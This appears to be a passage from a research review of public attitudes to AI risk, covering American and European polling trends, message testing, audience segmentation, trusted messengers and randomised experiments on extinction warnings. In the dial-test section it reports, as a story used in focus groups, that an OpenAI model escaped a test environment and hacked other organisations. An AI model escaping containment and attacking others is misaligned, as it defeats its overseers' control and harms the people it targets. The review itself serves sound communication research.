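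An organisation that tracked only the total, which stayed flat, would have missed opposite shifts in two age groups. The share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, while it fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Quinnipiac University's (2026) trend tables show a sharper recent change. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. That 11-point rise is well beyond the 4.5 points that chance could plausibly explain. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, though the two polls sampled different people and can't show whose views changed. The share who felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about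 AI hardly changed, going from 47% to 45%. Over the same year, the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, so people had more experience of their own to judge from, as well as more warnings.

Attitudes to AI also worsened in Gallup's polling with Bentley University, after improving for two years up to 2025. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. This may help to explain why positive views grew in the South Carolina tracker between mid-2024 and December 2025, since its four waves mostly fall within the period when Gallup also found attitudes improving.

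| Series | Question | Earlier result | Latest result up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
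| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| Gallup and Bentley University, in Semafor | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the United States over ten years | 42% (February to March 2026) | 39% (June to July 2026) |

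The small fall the Annenberg centre recorded is within the margin of error, so its panel shows no sign of a change during the first half of 2026.

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have also asked about AI several times, but seldom in the same words. In August 2025 the Reuters journalists Lange and Alper reported that 71% of Americans were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". The poll surveyed 4,446 adults online, according to Ticong's *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* (2025). The following June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) gave a figure of 53%. That question was about the respondent's own household, so the 18-point difference does not show that worry fell. People generally expect AI to hurt other people's jobs more than their own, as the Quinnipiac rows in the table show. Reuters/Ipsos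 has repeated one question since March 2026, on whether AI is having a negative impact on society. In August, the last reading before the September warnings, 36% said it was, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

In the American series, concern about AI rose between 2025 and the middle of 2026 on most of the repeated questions, most clearly on jobs. None of the questions in the table mentions extinction or loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues, reviewing polls up to late 2025, thought concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% and saw no strong evidence that worry about existential risk was growing.

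Attitudes to AI vary too much between countries for the American trend to represent the world. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, almost equal numbers of people said that AI excited them and that it made them nervous. People in Asia and Latin America leaned towards excitement, while those in Europe and North America leaned towards nervousness.

### High concern, low salience

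For *On the Razor's Edge* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), the Seismic Foundation measured both concern about AI and its salience, surveying about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found that 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But when respondents ranked the problems that mattered to them, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

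Seismic explains the gap by arguing that people see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure, not as a separate problem. A worker who fears replacement by software may therefore put unemployment at the top of the list and AI near the bottom. If so, some worry about AI is counted under other answers. This explanation suits Seismic's preference for opening with nearer harms. A simpler explanation is that AI does not matter much to people, who say it worries them only when a pollster asks. The rankings alone do not show which explanation is right, but pollsters could find out by asking people who named unemployment what they thought was causing it.

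Seismic and the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) have since run a survey in Sweden. Swedes named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society, and expected AI to make both worse. They were more pessimistic about AI than people in the five countries surveyed in 2025. Sweden was not in that earlier survey, so the results cannot show whether salience has changed anywhere.

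The standard measure of salience is a question about the most important problem facing the country. Gallup asks it every month in the United States and lets people answer in their own words. *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that the most common answers in February 2026 were government and poor leadership (29%) and immigration (20%). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the main answers across 107 countries and areas were the economy, work, governance and safety.

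Ipsos (2026) put a similar question to 1,215 Americans in late August. It reported results for 14 named problems, from the economy and jobs at 22% down to public health at 1%, and AI was not one of them. "Other" made up 7%, so at most 7% named AI itself, and the true figure is presumably far lower. But this method can also miss concern about AI, because anyone whose main fear was losing a job to it could easily have been counted under "Economy, unemployment, and jobs".

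An issue can influence how people vote even if few of them name it when asked for a single problem. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll with a looser question, in which the research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. This result is hard to compare with Seismic's because Public First asked about the future, allowed more than one concern, and included countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil. Part of the difference may reflect a real rise in salience within a year, but nobody can say how much until someone asks Seismic's question again in the same five countries.

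### What search volumes can stand for

People search for what has just caught their attention, and Google publishes data on these searches through a free service, Google Trends. It takes a term's share of all searches in a place and period, then scales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. The chart therefore doesn't show how many searches were made.

Trippenbach and colleagues charted worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" grew from a very low base and peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. The AI Safety Summit in Britain that November had little effect on them. They reached another small peak in August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI suicide" had also surged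 in April 2023, after reports of a Belgian man's death, and in October 2024, after reports of the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the August 2025 stories.

Seismic takes this as evidence that stories of personal tragedy, unlike warnings of extinction, interest the public in AI rules. The timing fits, but the scaling exaggerates the contrast. One enormous spike pushes every other line towards the bottom of the chart, so people may still have been searching for terms shown as "near zero". The results also depend on which search terms are counted. Somebody frightened by a documentary might type "will AI kill us" or ask a chatbot, and neither would count, while a search for "AI extinction" by somebody reading about AI in rhino conservation would.

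Searches also fall when people become familiar with a subject, so they can drop while awareness rises. The South Carolina researchers noticed that worldwide searches for ChatGPT had dipped from their peak by the end of 2025. But in their own surveys, the share of Americans who had heard a lot or a great deal about ChatGPT had nearly doubled in two years, and more Americans were using such tools.

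Search volume is therefore a reasonable measure of sudden curiosity, because it can show within days whether an event made people look something up, which no yearly poll can do. But it doesn't show how many people know about a risk, whether they believe in it or where they rank it. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative, note that sudden news events make it volatile, and recommend using repeated surveys and records of donations and memberships.

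### Counting news stories

News coverage comes a step earlier, since most people can only react to a warning after somebody reports it. To measure coverage, a researcher chooses a fixed set of outlets, counts the stories each week that contain certain words, and divides by the total number of stories those outlets published that week. Without the division, attention to AI could seem to grow just because the outlets published more stories overall.

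The count depends heavily on which outlets the researcher includes and how they treat copies of the same story. The Reuters story about the August 2025 poll ran on an American radio station's website, and the one about the June 2026 poll ran in a Malaysian newspaper. Counting each copy separately would record one poll as dozens of signs of interest. Most news databases also miss podcasts and short videos, where many young adults, the group whose concern has grown most, now hear about AI.

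Even a careful count of news stories measures only what journalists published. Unless researchers weight stories by audience, a front-page investigation counts the same as an item nobody read. An article that mocks the idea of extinction also counts the same as one that endorses it. That may not matter for measuring awareness, because readers of either article have heard of the idea, but researchers measuring concern need to read a sample of the stories and record their tone.

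Pollsters can fill part of the gap by asking whether people followed a particular story, as Reuters/Ipsos did in September 2026, or what they think of the coverage. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that 21% of Americans thought AI was being made a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% thought it was being made a smaller deal. Yam had half expected more people to be tired of the subject.

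### What a good tracker would contain

A tracking survey for this field would first measure awareness of specific claims. It would ask people to describe in their own words any dangers of AI they have heard of, and then ask whether they have heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction. It would also ask about an invented claim, to estimate how many people say yes to anything. Separate questions would measure concern about existential risk and concern about nearer harms, because an average of the two would hide what campaigners disagree about. To measure salience, the survey would ask an open question about the most important problem, then ask what people think causes the problem they name. It would also ask what action they have taken.

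The questions would have to keep the same wording for years, even if someone thought of a better version, and the samples would have to be large. For a change of 3 percentage points near 50% to fall outside the margin of error, each wave needs about 2,100 people in a simple random sample, or about 3,600 with a design effect like the Annenberg centre's. Even then, a true change of exactly 3 points would fall outside the margin only about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the observed change as to enlarge it. Monthly or quarterly surveys would help to separate the effect of one event from the next, and weekly counts of searches and news stories would show what had happened between surveys.

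None of the existing series does all this. Pew's surveys are large enough, with 3,488 people in June 2026, but it asks its long-running question only once a year, and that question does not mention extinction. Gallup asks about the most important problem every month, without a follow-up about AI. The South Carolina tracker repeats its questions in regular waves, though it concentrates on media, work and education. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* collects the company's many AI polls, but they were designed for different clients and purposes. Seismic's survey is the closest in subject matter, but Seismic has not yet repeated it in any country.

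Adding a question to the Annenberg centre's surveys may be the cheapest way to start. The centre has a randomly selected panel and publishes its design effects, and 93% of the people it interviewed in early 2026 answered again in the summer. Across the two surveys, it asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life, including household bills and the creative arts. Losing control of AI was not one of them, so a funder could ask the centre what it would charge to add a question about it.

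## Tests of which messages people prefer, and which audiences to address

Campaigners can learn from polls that people worry about AI, but not which message to use. To compare messages, they can use maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which people pick the best and worst of a few messages at a time. When people rate each message separately instead, many give nearly all of them high marks, which makes the messages hard to compare.

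Much of the case for opening with nearer harms rests on Seismic's MaxDiff study with Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online survey panels to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length, but some stated a risk, some appealed to what other people think, and some told a story.

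### How choices become scores

Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. That makes 60 showings per person, or about 3.3 for each message. Across 1,063 people, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Suppose a message about jobs appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 700 times. Its score is (1,200 − 700) / 3,500, or about 0.14. Scores range from −1, if people always pick the message as least compelling, to 1, if they always pick it as most compelling. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as most compelling a quarter of the time and as least compelling a quarter of the time, so every score would be about zero.

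Chance has little effect on scores from a sample this large. If all 3,500 showings were independent, the margin of error for a message scoring near zero would be 1.96 × √(0.5 / 3,500), or about 0.02. The same people answer repeatedly, so the true margin may be up to twice that, and weighting widens it a little more.

Every question produces one winning message and one losing message, so the 18 scores must average about zero. The scores show only how the messages compare with each other, and they could be the same whether all 18 bored people or all 18 would have led them to protest.

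### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also scored very well. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the subject appealed to people regardless of the wording. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, the last of which ranked lowest.

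The ranking of messages varied between groups. People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Women favoured messages about children more than men did. Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, while those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

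In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results by calling existential risk the worst theme across all demographics. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. A representative sample of this size contains only about 120 people that young, so the exception could be due to chance. It is worth checking with a larger sample because concern about AI has risen most among young adults in Pew's polls.

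The researchers also held focus groups, which cast some doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. People can therefore rate a message as the most compelling and still respond to it by taking a course rather than signing a petition.

### Three psychological explanations

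Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why people resist messages about extinction, all drawn from research on other subjects. They acknowledge that they have inferred, without direct experimental evidence, that the same mechanisms apply to AI.

The researchers first point to terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their worldview, which can lead them to avoid or dismiss the reminder. Studies of cancer care and advertising support the theory, but the results of the message test fit it poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots are another reminder of death, yet focus group participants kept raising them, and the researchers consider them one of the most powerful subjects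 available.

Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. It could well make a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself seem absurd. But readers can reject a single sentence about extinction without calculating growth, and the study did not measure how well its respondents understood growth.

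The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. The researchers extend this finding about memory to what people engage with. It fits the ranking best of the three, since most people have a job or know a child. But people without children still ranked the children theme second, and Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes to AI, found that parents of children under 18 were no more concerned about AI threats to children than other adults were (38% compared with 41%). People may respond to harm to children because they think it is wrong, whether or not it could happen in their own family.

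Another, simpler explanation is that many people do not believe AI could cause human extinction. Someone who thinks the idea is silly will pick it as the least compelling of four messages, even if they have no fear of death or difficulty with exponential curves. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which the public considers catastrophe unlikely. If people are avoiding thoughts of death, campaigners should change the subject, but if they are unconvinced, better evidence might persuade them.

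### From preference to persuasion

A preference ranking is weak evidence about which message changes minds. Someone who already fears losing their job may pick the message about jobs without changing their opinion, and a person who has never thought about extinction may pick the extinction message as the least compelling but still become more worried after reading it. Texts about extinction have changed readers' views in randomised experiments, and the MaxDiff results don't contradict this.

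The study could not have detected such a change. Nobody measured respondents' views of AI before and after the messages, every respondent saw messages on several themes, and there was no control group. The researchers also relied on respondents' own judgement of what would move them, which may be poor. A link to a real petition after each message would have given better evidence, if each person had seen only one message.

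Three sentences are also very few to represent a theme. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one sentence: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to about zero, the midpoint of the scale. Interviewing ten times as many people would not have solved this problem, because they would have judged the same three sentences for each theme. Only testing a wider range of sentences could show whether existential risk is a poor theme or whether the three messages about it were poor.

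Seismic's researchers also favour the strategy that won. *Messages, frames and messengers*, by the climate communications specialist who proposed an AI version of Climate Outreach, uses the study as evidence but describes it as a single report that argues for one way of mobilising people. This does not make the result wrong, but people who expect a theme to fail may write weaker sentences for it without meaning to. The test would be fairer if MIRI, which favours talking openly about extinction, wrote the extinction messages and Seismic wrote those about jobs.

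The study does give good evidence about first impressions. Americans who see one short line about AI are probably more likely to find it compelling if it is about jobs or children than if it is about extinction. This is useful for choosing a headline, but it may not apply to a film or a long article, which has time to make an argument.

### Ratings while people listen

A dial test records people's reactions to a longer message as they hear it. For the UK Compass, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults in November and December 2025. Each listened to recordings of five messages about AI policy, in random order, and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found the message at that moment. The slider started at 50, the neutral point, and respondents had to move it at least every two seconds. After each recording, they gave a considered rating.

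The table shows both kinds of rating, along with the considered ratings of the Alarmed Populists, the most anxious of the six groups Diffusion divides the British public into.

| Message | Live rating after 10 seconds | Considered rating, everyone | Considered rating, Alarmed Populists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright: AI companies need consent and must pay | 61.8 | 75.4 | 84 |
| Independent regulator that can switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 | 79 |
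| Workers and unions get a say | 61.9 | 72.2 | 79 |
| Long-term risk: keep AI under human control | 53.9 | Above 67.1 | 77 |
| Innovation and growth | 62.5 | 67.1 | 61 |

The message about long-term risk had the lowest live rating at the start and, at 66.1, at the end, but most groups rated it much higher once they had time to think. The innovation message had the highest live rating at the start but the lowest considered rating. Which message appears weakest therefore depends on whether a researcher uses the live or the considered ratings.

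Unlike MaxDiff, the dial has a neutral point, so a message can come last and still do fairly well. The long-term message ended 16 points above neutral. But some participants in the study's April 2026 focus groups were quick to dismiss the subject. One called the idea of losing control of AI "scaremongering", and another thought someone could simply pull out the plug.

A dial also cannot show whether a listener dislikes a message or the thing it describes. When the workers message described corporations replacing British staff with AI, ratings in two groups fell below 50. Diffusion read this as opposition to the corporations and a sign that the message was working. When the average for the long-term message slipped to 49.7 just after the recording ended, Diffusion read it as disagreement with the message. Either interpretation could be right, but the ratings alone are not grounds for treating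 the two dips differently. A recording about runaway AI describes something unpleasant from the start, which might explain some of its low opening score.

The five messages also differed in much more than their subject. The copyright message named American technology firms led by billionaires, and its average rose 11.6 points in eight seconds around the words "that's not progress; it's robbery". Diffusion concludes that messages do best when they name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and propose a remedy. This is plausible, but five messages are too few to establish a general rule. If the conclusion is right, a warning about losing control might do better by naming a company and describing something that had already happened.

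*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a similar test by Engagious, an American research firm, which ran two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in the summer of 2026. In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

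This supports the view that people reject warnings of catastrophe mainly because they do not believe them. But the evidence is thin, because Engagious gave no scores or participant numbers and also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Both scripts began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe. Campaigners who disagree about what to say first could test this order against the reverse.

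The July groups also supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a way to switch systems off in a crisis. Campaigners who want only measures like these may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction, but those who want a worldwide halt probably do.

### Dividing the public into groups

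Researchers usually report the results of message tests by age, sex or vote, but two 60-year-old women can have opposite views of AI. Segmentation groups people by their attitudes instead. Seismic grouped people this way using its June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries.

Respondents saw 15 pairs of opposed statements, which Seismic chose because they divide opinion, and marked where they stood between the two. The analysts put all 15 answers on a common scale and weighted each country equally. Many answers were correlated, so the analysts used principal component analysis to combine them into a smaller number of dimensions. This stops a subject from dominating the results because several questions covered it. The first three dimensions accounted for 49% of the variation in the answers.

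The analysts then used a clustering program to group people who were close together on these dimensions. The program estimated each person's probability of belonging to each group and assigned the person to the most likely one. The analysts chose 20 groups using a statistical criterion that balances fit to the data against complexity. They singled out five groups whose members were unusually concerned about AI or felt that it threatened their jobs, and were also more likely to take civic action.

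Of these five, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend concentrating on two:

- Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI a lot and mostly have mid-level office jobs. They would trust AI with tasks such as managing their finances, but they are twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. They join protests much more often than other people.
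- World Guardians, about 31 million people, are richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and watch television news. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war. Six in ten think there is too little regulation of AI.

The Seismic Foundation said in July 2025 that public opinion was "tinder-dry" in all five groups and that one scandal could set off a surge of activism. The groups are more politically active than average, but that is partly because Seismic chose them for it. Activism on other issues, such as climate change, may also not extend to AI.

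The recommended messages and the recommended audiences also come from different surveys. Seismic interviewed the five-country sample in June and tested the 18 messages on a separate American sample in October. It published the message results by characteristics such as age and sex, but not by the two segments. Messages about jobs seem well suited to Tech-Positive Urbanites, but less so to World Guardians, who feel fairly secure at work and already worry about AI in warfare. A second MaxDiff test that included the segmentation questions would be a cheap way to find out which messages each segment prefers.

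### Are the groups stable enough to target?

A clustering program will produce groups even if attitudes vary smoothly across the population, just as people can be divided into six height bands. Such groups might be useful, but a small change in answers could move someone near a boundary into another group. To test how real the groups are, researchers can split the sample in half and see whether both halves produce the same ones. They can also interview the same people a few months later and count how many have changed groups. Trippenbach and colleagues report neither check.

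Another problem is that the groups are small within each country. Twenty groups among 10,000 people average 500 members, or about 100 per country. A percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a description of World Guardians in Poland, for example, would be very rough.

Diffusion's earlier work gives some reason for confidence in these groups. Its *California AI Compass*, which surveyed 1,400 Californians, divided respondents into groups that closely resemble the ones Diffusion later found in Britain. However, the British team kept the Californian groups and only split one in two. This shows that the categories can describe both places, but analysts who started afresh might have drawn different ones.

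The six British groups range from Market Optimists, who mostly find AI exciting, to Disengaged Traditionalists, who are mostly over 55 and seldom use it. Diffusion says that membership predicts people's views on policy better than any single demographic trait. Some of that is automatic, since it built the groups from answers about AI. A more informative result is that two groups with equally heavy use of AI can differ greatly in how concerned they are about it. Among the Pragmatic Sceptics, 82% have used AI and 81% are concerned about it, while among the Market Optimists, 81% have used it and 27% are concerned. Teaching people to use AI is therefore unlikely to determine their opinion of it.

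Even a stable group may be hard to reach, because campaigners cannot buy adverts aimed directly at Pragmatic Sceptics. They have to target something observable, such as the websites people visit. In Diffusion's platform figures, 32% of Pragmatic Sceptics use Reddit, the highest share of any group, but so do 22% of Market Optimists. Combining these figures with the size of each group suggests that Pragmatic Sceptics make up no more than about 36% of British adults on Reddit. Most people who saw an advert there would therefore belong to other groups.

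Segmentation can still help campaigners notice an audience the field has neglected. Alarmed Populists make up about a fifth of the British public, and 57% of them had signed a petition in the past year. They are older and rely more on Facebook and traditional media, so a campaign that relies on podcasts and YouTube would miss many of them.

### Tests on simulated audiences

Safe to Say checks its advice on simulated audiences, which are AI models playing particular kinds of people. Its *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how* describes a panel of 17, including political staffers, reporters and members of the public. Each first decides whether it would read the message, then analyses it. Another test simulates a staffer describing a message to a colleague, who then passes it on. In one example, a complaint about $175 million of political spending by AI companies became, after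 three retellings, a vague wish to stop technology firms donating to campaigns.

Safe to Say describes its method as a screening tool, not a poll or a prediction, and its staff overrule the results when they think a message would backfire later. But it also tells readers that its "stress-tested message changes minds", which a simulation alone cannot establish.

Safe to Say's results also depend on its sources, which include the Seismic message test. If its simulated public prefers messages about jobs to messages about extinction, that may only repeat what Seismic found. The project wrongly describes that test as a ranking across five audience segments, although the segments came from the other survey. Some of its advice on wording, such as preferring "standards" to "regulation", comes from research on climate messages and may not apply to AI.

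Validating simulated audiences would require recording their predictions for a large set of new messages, then testing the same messages on real people in a randomised experiment. The messages and results must not already be in the models' training data. The simulation should also predict better than a simpler method, such as asking three experienced campaigners to guess. The test must include messages that the simulation rejected, because a simulation can look accurate if people like every message it passes, even if it rejects better ones.

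Simulated audiences are least reliable for predicting how people who distrust both AI and surveys would react, because such people leave little data to check the simulation against.

### Whom people trust to deliver the message

Whether people accept a message may depend on who delivers it. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The more trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. Among those who knew most about what AI can already do, 26% trusted nobody, so well-informed audiences are not necessarily easier to convince.

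People do not always get their information from the sources they trust. Bryson Gillette found that the leading sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators, so a university researcher may need a reporter or a video maker to reach most people.

In Britain, Diffusion measured how favourably people viewed possible messengers, subtracting the share with an unfavourable view from the share with a favourable one. Independent regulators scored highest at +26, while AI companies scored −24 and American AI companies −33. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, scored −8, mostly because few people know it; more than half had no opinion. The police also scored near the top, although few people would ask them whether AI could escape human control, so a favourable view of an institution is not the same as trust in what it says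 about AI.

These ratings matter because AI risk communicators often quote company heads, whose signatures gave the 2023 extinction statement much of its force. In the Engagious groups, warnings from company heads worked on liberals but not on conservatives. Elon Musk divides British voters even more sharply, as 44% of supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK view him favourably, compared with 3% of Green voters.

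No one in Britain seems ready to take the executives' place. None of the 48 people in Diffusion's focus groups could name anybody they trusted on AI. One complained that "there's no Brian Cox for AI", referring to the physicist who presents popular science programmes. Diffusion also estimated which professions each of its six groups trusts. These estimates would help anyone who wanted to train doctors or clergy to talk about AI, but Diffusion projected them from an Ipsos survey about trust in general, using a method with an average error of about 10 points.

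Most surveys about messengers cannot separate reactions to the speaker from reactions to the claim. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* found that 67% of Americans distrusted leaders in government and technology who say AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 26% trusted them. Some respondents may distrust the leaders themselves, and others may think the claim is false.

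For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against working people, and 38% with Sam Altman's hopes for scientific progress. Agreement was lowest, at 32%, for the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's statement led partly because it is mild, and few people would object to developers having moral discernment.

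A follow-up could measure the effect of the speaker by giving everyone the same warning and crediting it at random to a university researcher, a company head, a doctor or a priest. Each version would need about 770 people for a five-point difference between two speakers to fall outside the margin of error. The four versions would need roughly 3,100 people in total, half as many as Toscano and Stone surveyed.

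## Randomised experiments on what changes minds

A randomised experiment uses chance to decide who sees a message and who does not. This splits people who already fear AI, and people who will hear about it on the evening news, roughly evenly between the two groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

The estimate of the effect is a subtraction:

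effect = average answer in the group that saw the message − average answer in the comparison group

Suppose people rate AI risk on a scale of 1 to 7, and the average is 4.6 among those who read an article and 4.3 among those who did not. The article raised the average by 0.3 points. Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 1.5 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

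The estimate also depends on what the comparison group does. If the group reads nothing, the difference includes any demand effect and the effect of spending five minutes thinking about AI. Giving the group a neutral article about AI removes some of these effects. If the group reads a rival message, the experiment shows which message moves people further, but not whether both moved them or neither did.

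### How many people an experiment needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96, also used in a poll's margin of error, limits the risk of mistaking luck for an effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d (80% power). To detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, a study needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

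On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, a tenth of a standard deviation is five percentage points. A study with 770 people per group would miss a true five-point difference half the time. Detecting a much larger effect, half a standard deviation, takes only 63 people per group.

Researchers can save money by asking the same question both before and after the message. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample size from 1,570 to about 800. But asking beforehand can alert people to what the researcher is studying.

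Each extra message in an experiment needs another group of participants, so it helps to discard weak messages early. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes one way to do so. Between December 2022 and August 2024 the institute, an American communications organisation, used short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments to test ways of explaining AI's social effects with a total of 8,255 people.

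### Whether warnings of extinction raise concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about harms already happening, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

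The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points among 3,000 Americans in February and by 0.25 points among 4,800 others in June. The June participants also answered on a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31 points, compared with the roughly 0.56 points that a proportionate rise would have been. The 0.31-point rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They needed that correction because they had registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 tests of an ineffective message shows an effect by chance, so 69 such tests would produce three or four false positives.

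Whole articles can raise concern too. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. Each article explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse it or it gets out of control. One article covered only the risks, one highlighted promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

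The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. The frightening article cut the share of people choosing "extremely low" to a third of the control group's and raised the share choosing "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, or from roughly 6 people to 27 in groups of about 300. Those 21 extra people may matter more to a campaign that needs a few committed volunteers than a small rise in everyone else's average rating.

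Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer reading material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 100 Americans recruited through Prolific excerpts from three published articles about severe risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The analysis included the 97 who passed a reading test. Afterwards, these readers saw AI's effect on society as worse and were less confident that safety testing works. Their views on whether humans would lose control of AI did not clearly change, and they were no more likely to expect AI to replace human workers.

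The study's Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real change than no change, were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. But the study compared the same 97 people before and after reading, with no comparison group, so part of the change may be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want.

The result on safety testing has a further weakness, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after the reading. If the later questions were more likely to produce doubtful answers, confidence would seem to fall even if the articles had no effect. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more trustworthy. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to read articles on severe risks and others to read neutral articles,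 and both groups answered the same questions. Anyone could therefore use their published data to make a proper randomised comparison.

### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint, made by critics such as Emily Bender, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. If they are right, participants who had just read about extinction should have cared less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than the control group did.

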